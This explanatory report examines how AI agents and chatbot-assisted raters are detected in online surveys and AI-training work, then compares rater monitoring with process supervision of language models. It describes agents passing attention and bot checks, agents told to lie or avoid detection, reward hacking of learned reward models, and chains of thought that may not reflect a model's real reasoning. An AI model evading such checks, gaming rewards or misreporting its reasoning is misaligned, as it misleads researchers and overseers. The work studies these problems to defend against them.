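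Prolific paid for the study, which measured the quality of participants that the company sells access to. The lead author, Gordon, and one other author work for Prolific, and a third used to advise it. The remaining authors are academics who told Retraction Watch that Prolific had not paid them for their contributions. Westwood declined an invitation to take part and objected that outsiders can't verify the results, because Prolific has not given them access to the check. The objection applies most strongly to the low figures, since any agent the check can't detect would count as a person.

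An independent blind test of detection tools would help. DeLuca (2026) described plans for a competition in which judges at MIT would mix surveys from 500 people with 500 runs of each competing agent, and the tools would have to tell them apart. Identifying agents and not flagging people would count equally in the scoring. If a tool flagged none of the 500 people, its false positive rate would probably be below 0.6%.

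*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) reports much higher rates of suspected agents. Between 6% and 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI detection tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. (This measured rate matches the upper limit for Prolific's check only by coincidence.) If the tests caught every agent and online participants were otherwise like the people tested in person, the share of agents would be roughly 4% to 40%. But some online participants may have failed because they were working alone at home and were less attentive than people in a room with a researcher, so the share of agents on these platforms is still uncertain.

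### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) published the code and data for *FP-Agent*, a more open test of process signals. They built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. Seven commercial and open-source browsing agents made 1,000 visits each, and 56 students did each task three times on their own computers. The researchers then trained a classifier to identify which agent, if any, had produced each visit.

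Using 50 measurements of typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour, the classifier distinguished agents from people almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.9994. People moved the mouse continuously between clicks, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target. People also typed more slowly and much less regularly than agents. Some agents filled in each box in one step instead of typing.

When the researchers tested the classifier on a task that was not in its training data, the score fell sharply, to between 0.63 and 0.80 depending on the task. Some of the errors may matter little to a buyer, since mistaking one agent for another lowers this score as much as mistaking an agent for a person. Still, anyone who trains a detector on a survey shouldn't expect it to work equally well on preference comparisons.

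Adding technical details about the browser, such as screen size and installed fonts, raised the scores on new tasks to between 0.93 and 0.97. Part of this gain may come from the study's design. The agents ran on a few test machines or their makers' servers, while the students used their own computers, so the classifier could partly have learned to recognise the machines. A rater who ran an agent on a home computer would be harder to detect this way. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may well share such details in practice.

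They also tried the free bot protection from Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic for many websites. It fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself.

Xu and Malkin tested three agents, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, on their drone survey in February 2026. They ran each agent 90 times, using three versions of the survey and three prompts. The agents completed the survey in only 63 of the 270 runs. Gemini never completed it, having read in the consent form that the researchers wanted answers from people.

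| Version of the survey | Claude | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 17 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Asks people not to use AI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Blocks pasting | 18 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

A polite request always stopped Claude and usually stopped Perplexity. Similar requests had only a modest or uncertain effect on human participants. Blocking pasting stopped Perplexity, which entered text by pasting, but not Claude, whose text appeared without any paste or key events. The paste rules for human respondents would therefore have caught Perplexity but missed Claude, although text without such events is suspicious in a log that contains other activity.

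In 61 of the 63 completed surveys, the agent also reported that an AI had filled in the answers. A year earlier, Operator's answers had been the opposite. Xu and Malkin recommend asking the question because it takes almost no effort, but they note that a user could tell an agent to lie. In their trials, asking the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish the survey. This protection comes from the companies that train the models, so a buyer can't count on it when someone uses a different model.

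### Newer and cheaper agents

Two papers from September 2026 tested agents that people can run on their own computers without paying a fee for each survey. Panda and colleagues ran three small, freely available language models through a short survey, 600 times in total. The models passed all the attention checks on the survey's text and image pages.

These models could not process images, but they answered the image questions correctly by reading descriptions of the pictures in the page's code. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with meaningless labels, accuracy on the image questions and the image attention check fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. The agents still submitted the survey about as often as before.

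Removing image descriptions worked less well against models that could process images. Two of the three that Panda and colleagues tried never finished the survey, but the third lost much less accuracy without the descriptions than the text-only models did, and it still did well on the image attention check. Removing the descriptions also disadvantages honest participants who are blind and rely on them.

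*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) compared nine agents with 3,242 people recruited through Prolific. Each agent completed the same survey about attitudes to AI 40 times. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught all nine.

| Check | Agent runs caught | Agents caught on every run |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 0% | 0 of 9 |
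| Asking whether the respondent used AI | 6% | 0 of 9 |
| Visual illusion | 14% | 0 of 9 |
| Paste logging | 22% | 2 of 9 |
| reCAPTCHA score | 34% | 2 of 9 |
| Hidden instruction (most effective version) | 56% | 5 of 9 |
| Hidden checkbox | 59% | 1 of 9 |

reCAPTCHA looks much worse in Rilla and colleagues' results than in Prolific's test, partly because they used different cut-offs. reCAPTCHA, a Google service, scores each visit from 0 (probably a bot) to 1 (probably a person). Prolific flagged anything below 0.9, while Rilla and colleagues flagged scores of 0.5 or less. The agents in Prolific's test averaged 0.69, so many of them would have passed at the lower cut-off.

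A combination of three checks did better and would have caught all 360 runs. The hidden instruction caught five agents on every run, paste logging caught two others, and reCAPTCHA caught the remaining two. But it is easy to pick out such a combination once the results are known, and it might do worse on other agents. Screen readers may also read some kinds of hidden text aloud to blind people, so a buyer would need to know how often honest people follow the hidden instruction.

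Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people best. The cheapest agents differed most from people in what they wrote, but least in their timing and actions. This is bad for buyers of comparisons that need only a click, because those comparisons produce no writing to check. However, the study's behavioural measures covered only response times and counts of actions such as pasting, and did not include mouse movement, which worked well for Wang and colleagues.

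The advantage of written answers may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers converted each text into a long list of numbers and measured how far the average agent was from the average person. Such distances tend to grow with the length of the list, while a measure such as total time is a single number. A large distance between two averages also doesn't show how many individual respondents a text check would misclassify.

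Cost used to be a reason to expect few agents in surveys. The cheapest agents cost only electricity to run once the computer was set up, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey. The study paid its human participants £0.75. Rilla and colleagues do not claim that anyone could profit from this at scale, but they doubt that cost will keep deterring people.

Both papers probably understate what agents can do now. Rilla and colleagues collected their agent data in January and February 2026, some of it with models that were already old. Panda and colleagues chose models small enough to run on one ordinary machine. Neither team tuned its agents to beat the checks.

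### What the traces are evidence of

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested whether these detectors recognise something about how a language model thinks. They expected agents to pause while the model processed a page and then act in a quick burst, so they designed four timing measurements to capture this rhythm. They also measured more basic properties of the browser events, such as how often the mouse moved.

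A classifier trained on people, older bots and agents detected all 1,025 agent sessions, even after the researchers removed all four measurements of the rhythm and left only the basic properties. Just two of the original 17 measurements were ultimately sufficient. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the classifier was detecting the automation tool, the software that turns the model's decisions into clicks and typing. The tool they studied doesn't reproduce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse produces.

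Detection can be nearly perfect today and still be fragile, because the traces come from design choices in the tool, which its designers can change without changing the language model. Choudhary and colleagues studied one model working through one tool, and they expect agents that send their input in other ways to need different detectors. Wang and colleagues found that the agents they tested did nothing to hide, and they predict an arms race as agents behave more like people.

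The same experiments show that a perfect detection rate can be misleading. A classifier based on one measurement alone caught every agent, but only because it labeled every respondent an agent, and two thirds of its flags were wrong.

Signals that seem to reflect mental processes have also misled researchers. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) follows earlier work by the same team, which used patterns in response times to suggest that bots might have entered one of its datasets from Prolific. Another researcher, Chetverikov, then showed that those patterns were not enough to establish that bots were present, and the team accepted the correction.

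A check for automation tools therefore doesn't show a buyer whether anyone thought about the answer. Suppose a rater reads the bleach pair, decides that A is better and has an agent fill in the form. The log will look automated, although the rater made the judgement. A careless rater, or one who copies a chatbot's choice from a phone, will pass the check because a person moved the mouse.

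## Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers: how reviewers look for AI use and how raters respond

The companies that supply OpenAI with raters have other contractors do much of the checking for AI use by reading the raters' work. Cox reported this in September 2026, based on internal documents and interviews with three people working on OpenAI projects. According to one document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

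*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes the work of hundreds of contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers. A rater on Project Lily reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user wants, then rates and critiques several answers. The summaries and critiques give reviewers text to inspect, which a rating alone would not.

The contractors must do all this without AI. Two of the three told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using it, and one called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor, which employed two of the three, said its contracts forbid using language models and it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. Neither the contractors nor Mercor said how many people had been dismissed, so the case shows that the ban is enforced but not how common AI use is.

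### What reviewers look for

Reviewers watch for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many em dashes, and very fast work. Their instructions tell them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". The instructions also ban GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable, and forbid reviewers from using AI themselves, even for grammar or translation.

Looking at the overall pattern makes sense if the clues are independent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and each of three clues appears in 60% of AI-assisted work and 15% of honest work. A reviewer who acts on one particular clue flags 60 AI users and 135 honest raters, so only 31% of the flags are correct. A reviewer who requires all three clues flags about 22 AI users and 3 honest raters, so 88% of the flags are correct, but nearly four fifths of the AI users go undetected.

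But these clues, like paste and window-switch alarms, are probably not independent. A former copywriter may write quickly, in polished prose with plenty of em dashes, and these habits will appear in every task the reviewer reads.

One contractor told Cox that reviewers also often post an example in Slack, a workplace chat program, and ask each other whether it is AI. "Usually the answer is yes," the contractor said. This may be because people post only the most suspicious examples. These answers are weak evidence that the reviewers are right, because they rarely find out who used a chatbot, and a group that shares a mistaken belief about em dashes will keep confirming it.

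Nobody has published an error rate for these reviewers. In the Korean experiment by Roh and colleagues, where it was known which texts used AI, human readers wrongly flagged 31% of those written without it. Those readers saw short answers by strangers, so a reviewer with months of someone's work should do better, but it is hard to say by how much.

Even a low error rate affects many people on a project this size. If a monthly review wrongly removed 0.5% of 10,000 honest raters, 50 would lose their work in the first month. Over a year the total would be about 580, if the errors fell at random each month and nobody replaced the raters who were removed.

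### Accusations without reasons

The document also tells reviewers, "Do not tell evaluators why you suspect AI." (Evaluators are the raters.) The stated reason is that people can hide AI use more easily if they know what reviewers look for.

Reviewers have reason to worry about telling raters which clues they look for, since a rater who learns that em dashes look suspicious can remove them in seconds. Secrecy better protects little-known clues, such as a particular pattern in the browser log. Hiding the best-known clues achieves little because they are hardly secret any more.

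Withholding the reason for an accusation seriously harms innocent raters, because they can only deny it, as a guilty rater would. If they knew they were suspected for working too fast, they could explain that the prompt closely resembled one from the day before. If they knew the problem was their style, they could produce essays they wrote before ChatGPT existed. One contractor, who admitted using AI, showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. A letter like that would give an innocent person little specific to respond to.

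Withholding reasons also hurts the company. Successful appeals are one of the few ways it could learn which clues mislead its reviewers, and raters can't appeal effectively against a charge they haven't seen. The company could instead withhold reasons only while it investigates, then disclose the evidence before it dismisses anyone. It could also ask the rater to do a few similar tasks under supervision and compare the results.

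The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires platforms to give written reasons when they suspend or close a worker's account with the help of an automated system. It may not help a rater accused by a human reviewer who used no such system.

Where projects routinely end abruptly, a rater who loses one may not know whether a reviewer has accused them of anything. Longreads excerpted a screenwriter's account of being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. The dismissals were always abrupt, and sometimes the work page vanished. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

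### Workers who expect to get away with it

In July 2026, New Scientist published an investigation of the same problem. According to *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian news report, the investigation found that many people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots to do the work, against company rules.

Forum user Infrapink posted passages, apparently from this investigation, that quote two workers under false names. One of them, "Alice," feels no guilt about using ChatGPT for training tasks. She finds it easy to avoid detection by telling the chatbot to leave out em dashes and other giveaways, and says "it's only the sloppiest of users that get caught."

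"Bob" used AI secretly while working for a training platform called Outlier, which then promoted him to a role that included catching others who did the same. In a passage another user added to the discussion, he says management wavered between light tolerance and an outright ban.

These accounts come from people who chose to talk to a journalist, so they can't establish how common AI use is, but they do show how the style check can fail. If Alice is right, reviewers mostly notice the careless AI users, and may conclude that AI-written work is easy to recognise. Some of the people checking the work will also be former AI users if output that passes review leads to promotion, as it did for Bob.

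### How academic researchers handle the same suspicion

Researchers who buy written answers from crowd workers face a similar decision with less at stake. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of 100 researchers had noticed AI-written responses, as had 60% of those with more than five years of experience. The experienced researchers may have been better at spotting AI use, or they may have run more studies.

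Like OpenAI's reviewers, most of the 44 researchers relied on impressions. The most common signs were AI-like style and unusual speed. Nineteen researchers mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic, and 14 mentioned close similarity between different workers' answers. Leftover chatbot formatting marks, which are harder to explain away, also came up 14 times. Only five researchers had used an automatic detector. Nine had firmer evidence because workers had told them they had used AI.

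Some of the 44 rejected submissions (38.6%), while others took no action against the workers. Their treatment of the data varied too, and some used more than one approach:

| What researchers did with suspected AI answers | Researchers, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Excluded them | 25 |
| Kept them with a label | 12 |
| Analysed them separately | 11 |
| Kept them without special treatment | 6 |

The second and third options are useful when the evidence is uncertain. A researcher can label doubtful answers and run the analysis with and without them to see whether the conclusion changes, without denying anyone pay. An AI developer could give doubtful ratings less weight in training while it gathers more evidence about the rater.

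The researchers also had more varied views about what should count as misconduct. Of the 120 who answered a question about acceptable AI use, 14 said it was never acceptable, while 61 said some help was fine in certain situations. Twenty-two of those 61 accepted using AI to polish the language of an answer, which OpenAI's reviewers are not allowed to do.

Most respondents worked in language technology, and people worried about AI use were probably more likely to take part. The survey is therefore better evidence of how researchers respond to suspected AI use than of how many studies contain AI-written answers.

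### Software that watches the whole computer

A script in the task page can't see what a rater does in other programs, so some companies monitor the whole computer. According to the passage about Bob that another forum user posted in reply to Infrapink, Outlier used a program called Hubstaff to take screenshots of workers' desktops at random intervals, and Bob searched them for chatbots.

A screenshot of a chatbot beside the task is much stronger evidence than an em dash, but getting one takes luck. Suppose the software takes screenshots at random moments, once every ten minutes on average, and a rater has a chatbot on screen for a total of five minutes a day. The chance of catching it is about 39% in one day and 92% over a five-day week, but zero if the rater uses a phone instead.

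At six screenshots an hour, 10,000 people working eight hours a day would produce 480,000 screenshots daily. Many would be irrelevant because they showed only the task, and others might show private messages or a bank account. On a project like Lily, the task can also contain personal details. OpenAI told Cox that it filters these out before raters see the prompts, but that the filter can miss some. Screenshot software running during such work would copy ChatGPT users' conversations into another database.

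Mercor's contractors have said that a program called Insightful timed their work to the second, showed a prompt asking if they were working when they hadn't typed for a few minutes, and could lead to deductions for time it classed as unproductive. Companies that use such software say they need it to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI.

Some workers switched off Insightful, the software meant to stop them from using chatbots. A television producer did so while reading instructions, to stay within the target time for each task, and worked unpaid when a task overran. A retail specialist, whose target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, turned the software off and asked chatbots for help.

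### The Mercor breach

In March 2026, intruders broke into Mercor's systems. *Mercor Data Breach* presents the position of Hausfeld, a law firm suing the company on behalf of people whose data may have been exposed. The complaint, filed on 21 April, alleges that the attackers got in through a compromised version of LiteLLM, an open-source program, and took about four terabytes of data. According to the complaint, Mercor had collected recorded interviews, facial biometrics, bank details and screenshots that Insightful had taken on people's own devices.

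The complaint cites reports that the stolen data consisted of about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. This breakdown doesn't list screenshots separately, so it doesn't show whether the attackers obtained any, or how many.

At least seven class actions followed the breach, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The plaintiffs also allege that Mercor shared data from monitoring contractors' computers with its clients. The Jerusalem Post reports that Mercor denied wrongdoing.

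Hausfeld says that Mercor fed people's data into automated scoring systems and review tools for clients, creating profiles that those people could not effectively see, correct or challenge. If so, a wrong inference from a screenshot could follow someone from project to project and, as with a secret accusation, they would have little chance to answer it.

### Paying for the part a buyer can measure

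Raters who switch off a timer so they can read more slowly are responding to what the company measures. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the tasks. If the tasks compete for a worker's time or energy, higher pay for the measured ones draws effort away from the rest.

In a job with one measured and one unmeasured part, their result for the best rate of pay on the measured part can be written as

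best rate = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + N).

B₁ is what one more unit of measured effort is worth to the buyer, and B₂ is what one more unit of unmeasured effort is worth. The number k is how much unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. N grows with the noise in the measurement and the worker's dislike of risk.

Suppose a unit of visible activity, such as scrolling and typing, is worth $1 to the buyer, a unit of careful thought is worth $2, and there is no noise (N = 0). If activity doesn't displace any thought, the best rate to pay for activity is $1 per unit. If each unit of activity displaces a quarter of a unit of thought, the best rate is $0.50, and if it displaces half a unit, the best rate is zero. The buyer then does better with a fixed wage, assuming that raters take some care without extra pay, though some raters take none.

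This example compares four ways of paying raters for preference comparisons. A careful rater spends 12 minutes on each comparison, moves the mouse or types for 5 of those minutes, and is right 85% of the time. A busy-looking rater spends 8 minutes, is active for 7, and is right 65% of the time. A rater who copies a chatbot spends 2 minutes, is active for 1, and is right 90% of the time. The table shows what each rater would earn per hour under each scheme, with rates set so that the careful rater always earns $30.

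| Rater | Fixed hourly wage | Pay per active minute | Pay per task | Pay for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Busy-looking | $30 | $63 | $45 | $19 |
| Copies a chatbot | $30 | $36 | $180 | $206 |

Pay per active minute more than doubles the income of a rater who scrolls constantly and thinks little. When pay depends on accuracy, the buyer pays about $8.60 for each right answer and deducts the same for each wrong one, using gold questions to estimate the total. This penalises the rater who scrolls constantly but rewards the one who copies most. A fixed wage gives raters no reason to copy or pretend to work, but it also pays someone who leaves the page open and does nothing.

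The example assumes an unlimited supply of tasks. A daily cap on tasks would greatly reduce what the copier could earn, but the copier could still finish early and take another job.

Mercor's contractors described hourly pay combined with activity tracking and a target time for each task. Pay and tracking give raters an incentive to look busy, but they also have an incentive to record less time than they spend, because of the target. If a task pays $40 an hour and takes six hours against a target of three and a half, a rater who records only the target time earns $140, or about $23 per hour worked.

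When raters hide hours, the log also stops being a reliable record of how the work was done. The company sees careful work that apparently took three and a half hours, and may reasonably conclude that the target is realistic or even generous. Raters who report their true hours then look slow. Economists describe a related problem called the ratchet effect, in which an employer responds to good results under one target by setting a harder one.

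### What happens when employers monitor people

Few, if any, published experiments have tested monitoring software on AI trainers, but psychologists and economists have studied it in many other jobs. Two large reviews found little effect on average performance. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people. Monitoring had a correlation of −0.01 with performance and 0.11 with stress.

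Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached almost the same figures from 70 samples in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior*. Monitoring also correlated with slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules or wasting time (0.09).

These effects are small. If the two groups were of equal size, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen monitored worker is more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time. Some of the studies are surveys, which leave the direction of cause unclear, since employers may install monitoring because people are already breaking rules. The two reviews also draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

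Thiel, Bonner and colleagues tested rule-breaking more directly in *Stripped of Agency*. In an experiment, people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat on a task than people who weren't. The researchers argue that this happens because monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct and leave it to the monitor to enforce the rules. The effect was weaker among people who felt fairly treated.

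Monitoring has worked well in some businesses. Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Identifiable theft fell about 22%, and revenue rose about 7%, a much larger sum than the theft itself. The improvement came mainly from existing employees changing their behavior rather than from replacing them.

The restaurants differ from rating work in a way that should matter under Holmström and Milgrom's theory. The restaurant software looked for theft in sales records, and a waiter who stops stealing can earn more by selling more and collecting larger tips. But a rater who stops using a chatbot and starts scrolling just so the software will record it is no more useful to the buyer than before.

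A field experiment in telephone call centres is closer to the raters' situation. Callers were paid partly by how many people they reported had agreed to donate, which gave them a reason to invent some. The employer checked a sample of these reports. *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), by Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, reports that many callers cheated more when checks seemed rarer, but a substantial share didn't respond at all. How callers responded was related to how well they thought the employer treated them.

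This suggests that a company with 10,000 raters probably employs some whom checks restrain and others who would do honest work anyway. Harsh monitoring could reduce the second group's goodwill toward the company. The average effect of zero in the reviews could be a gain from the first group offset by a loss from the second, though neither review establishes this.

### What to record

One strong argument for monitoring raters is that the alternatives are poor. A chatbot user can pass gold questions, and stylistic signs of AI use are weak evidence and easy to remove. Raters who do their own work also lose out when others use a chatbot to finish ten tasks in the time it takes to do one properly. A detailed log can also clear a rater whose critique a reviewer suspects because it is fluent. A record of the rater typing it over eleven minutes, with pauses and deletions, is good evidence that they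 didn't paste it in, though they could still have taken the idea from a chatbot on their phone.

This last use requires the company to show the log to the accused rater, or at least to consult it before dismissing them. The contractors' accounts don't show whether the companies that supply OpenAI do either.

Privacy objections apply mainly to monitoring outside the task. A log of keystrokes in the answer box contains little that the rater didn't choose to submit, apart from deleted drafts and accidental pastes, but a screenshot of a personal computer can show almost anything, including other people's messages. Raters formally consent to the software when they accept the contract, but someone who needs the job to pay rent can't easily refuse.

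The fairness objections apply to narrow logs too, since dictation software or a pause to look after a child can make an honest rater's log look unusual. If the company deducts inactive minutes from pay, raters also lose pay for time spent reading and thinking, which is most of the job.

In research on other workplaces, Ravid and colleagues found that workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was more transparent and less invasive. For raters, this would mean telling them what the script records, limiting the script to the task page, deleting the logs after a fixed period and keeping them separate from pay. Velutharambath and colleagues similarly suggest that, in studies that allow some AI use, logs can help researchers interpret answers rather than decide whom to exclude.

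A company could test this cheaply by randomly assigning raters to task-page logging, full-desktop monitoring or neither, and telling each group what it records. It could then compare the groups' accuracy on hidden gold questions and how many raters leave. To measure chatbot use, it could include comparisons that popular chatbots are known to get wrong and count how often each group makes the same mistake. This would also detect chatbot use on a phone, which neither kind of monitoring can do.

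## Process supervision of AI models compared with monitoring of raters

Developers who train AI models also have to choose between outcome supervision, which trains a model on whether its final answer is right, and process supervision, which trains it on judgements of the separate steps it took. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. This text contains very different information from a log of a rater's keystrokes, although checking keystrokes can look like process supervision applied to people.

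### A right answer with a wrong step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example in which one of their own models reached the right answer through a false step. The model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. It correctly worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied 6 by 2 to get 12.

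Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, while process supervision accepts the first step and rejects the second. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tests weighted mixtures of the two, which can be written as

reward = λP + (1 − λ)O.

P is the share of steps that are correct, O is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the weight on process. If the mask solution has two steps, P is 0.5 and O is 1, so it scores 0.55 with λ = 0.9 and 0.95 with λ = 0.1. A solution without mistakes scores 1 in both cases, so the wrong step is penalized substantially only when λ = 0.9.

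### The experiments of 2022 and 2023

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained two versions of a model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. For outcome supervision, they trained one version on its own solutions that reached the right answer. They trained the other to imitate full solutions written by people, which they counted as process supervision. Each version then made 96 attempts at every test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one.

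The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people check 200 right-answer solutions per model for wrong steps.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
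| Process | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Process supervision and outcome supervision produced almost the same share of right answers, and outcome supervision needed far less human writing. Process supervision affected the reasoning, so a developer who looked only at final answers would have missed most of the difference between the first two models.

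The figures for wrong steps are rough because judging steps was difficult, even in children's arithmetic, and raters often disagreed. The 19.8% is an average over two raters per solution. Both found a mistake in 7.9% of the solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%, so they disagreed about nearly a quarter of them.

Reward models trained only on final answers also learned something about the steps leading to them. Their predictions matched human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels they were trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where bad steps are less likely to make the result wrong.

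In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at OpenAI with harder competition problems. Raters labelled each step of a model's solution as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first mistake. The final training set had about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. If the model gave the two steps of the mask solution probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10, the solution would score 0.095, whereas a solution with two steps at 0.95 would score 0.90.

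The process-trained reward model only picked the best of many attempted solutions and did not change the model that wrote them. Its picks were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers, a difference of about 21 questions, and 61.3% for majority voting.

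These two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison that used the same solutions for both kinds of label. The large process-trained model replaced human raters and labelled either the steps or the whole solution. Step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Lightman and colleagues think the 2022 study found little difference in final answers because it had too few step labels.

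The step labels depended partly on outcomes. Lightman and colleagues told raters the correct final answer and mostly showed them solutions that a program had already marked wrong. They chose wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, since labels on these would improve it most. In the smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made labels about 2.6 times as useful.

Both teams also decided which raters to trust by checking their answers. Uesato and colleagues dropped the work of raters who agreed too little with others. Lightman and colleagues, who produced the best-known dataset for supervising a model's process, required raters to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 gold questions, then mixed more gold questions into the work. If each question counted once, a rater whose true rate of agreement was 80% would fail the entry test about 24% of the time,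 and one at 70% would pass about 28% of the time.

### Step-level rewards since 2025

Having people label each step is expensive, so many researchers generate the labels automatically. One common method has a model finish the solution several times from a given step and counts the step as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can mislabel steps, because the label depends on the final answer rather than on the step itself. In the mask problem, a model continuing from "there are 2 days in a day" would very likely still arrive at 12, and the program would label the nonsense as correct.

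Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team trained reward models on labels from three sources. They tested how well each model located the first mistake in a solution and how often it picked a correct answer from eight attempts.

| Source of step labels | Training examples | Locating mistakes (F1) | Picking a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the solution eight times | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
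| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human raters (OpenAI's dataset) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The ranking reverses between the two tests. The second test counts only final answers, so a reward model scores lower when it rejects a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The differences on this test are small, and majority voting, at 66.2%, beat all three reward models. But a developer who used only this test would choose the reward model that was worst at finding mistakes.

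Zhang, Zheng and colleagues then tested reward models on solutions like the one about masks, which had a right answer but a wrong step. The existing open models, and two that the team had trained on existing datasets, caught between 4% and 38% of these on average. The team's two new models caught 54% and 58%. These averages give seven grade-school problems the same weight as 259 olympiad-level ones. When all 521 cases count equally, the better model caught about 66%.

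Several reward models had also shifted towards judging outcomes. In more than 40% of solutions, they gave their lowest score to the last step, which usually contains the answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the common practice of tuning these models to pick correct answers.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, tried step rewards early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to tell whether an intermediate step is right, and a model trained against a learned judge of steps finds ways to exploit it. DeepSeek instead used fixed rules to reward right answers and correct formatting. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes reward hacking with a learned reward model for helpfulness, so the problem is not specific to step rewards.

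More recent work mostly tries to combine outcome rewards with step rewards. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome rewards as reliable if the answer checker is trustworthy, but uninformative about which steps helped. It describes step rewards as informative but open to bias and gaming. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for writing code that adds a reward for good reasoning only when the finished program is correct, so persuasive reasoning that leads to a wrong program earns no extra reward.

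Other papers look for better ways to judge steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a model to judge proofs written in ordinary language. *FaithMed* (2026) extends step rewards to medicine, using a rubric whose criteria include whether each step is faithful to the available evidence.

### When nobody can check the outcome

The best-known argument for supervising process concerns tasks where developers can't look up the answer, unlike in mathematics, where they usually can. The research organisation Ought made this argument in 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. If nobody can see how well something works, people have to judge whether it is built in the right way. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and the parts, even though they hadn't watched similar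 telescopes unfold.

Ought gives two reasons to train AI with process supervision. First, the outcomes of many important tasks, such as predicting the long-term consequences of a vaccine, arrive too late to learn from. Second, training on a measure of success will eventually encourage reward hacking. Rewarding each sensible step creates less incentive for it.

The main practical objection to process supervision, which Ought itself concedes, is that end-to-end training almost always does better on any single measure. End-to-end training adjusts the whole system to improve the final result, and it has beaten systems built from understandable parts in image recognition and language processing. Lightman and colleagues offer some contrary evidence, since their process-trained reward model was also better at finding right answers. But they tested the reward model in mathematics and did not use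 it to train the model that wrote the solutions.

Another objection is that process supervision needs someone who understands the process. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model to design computer chips by measuring the chips' power use and area, but judging each design decision takes an expert. People may also reject a good step because it is unfamiliar. And the steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer, because much of its computation never appears in its text.

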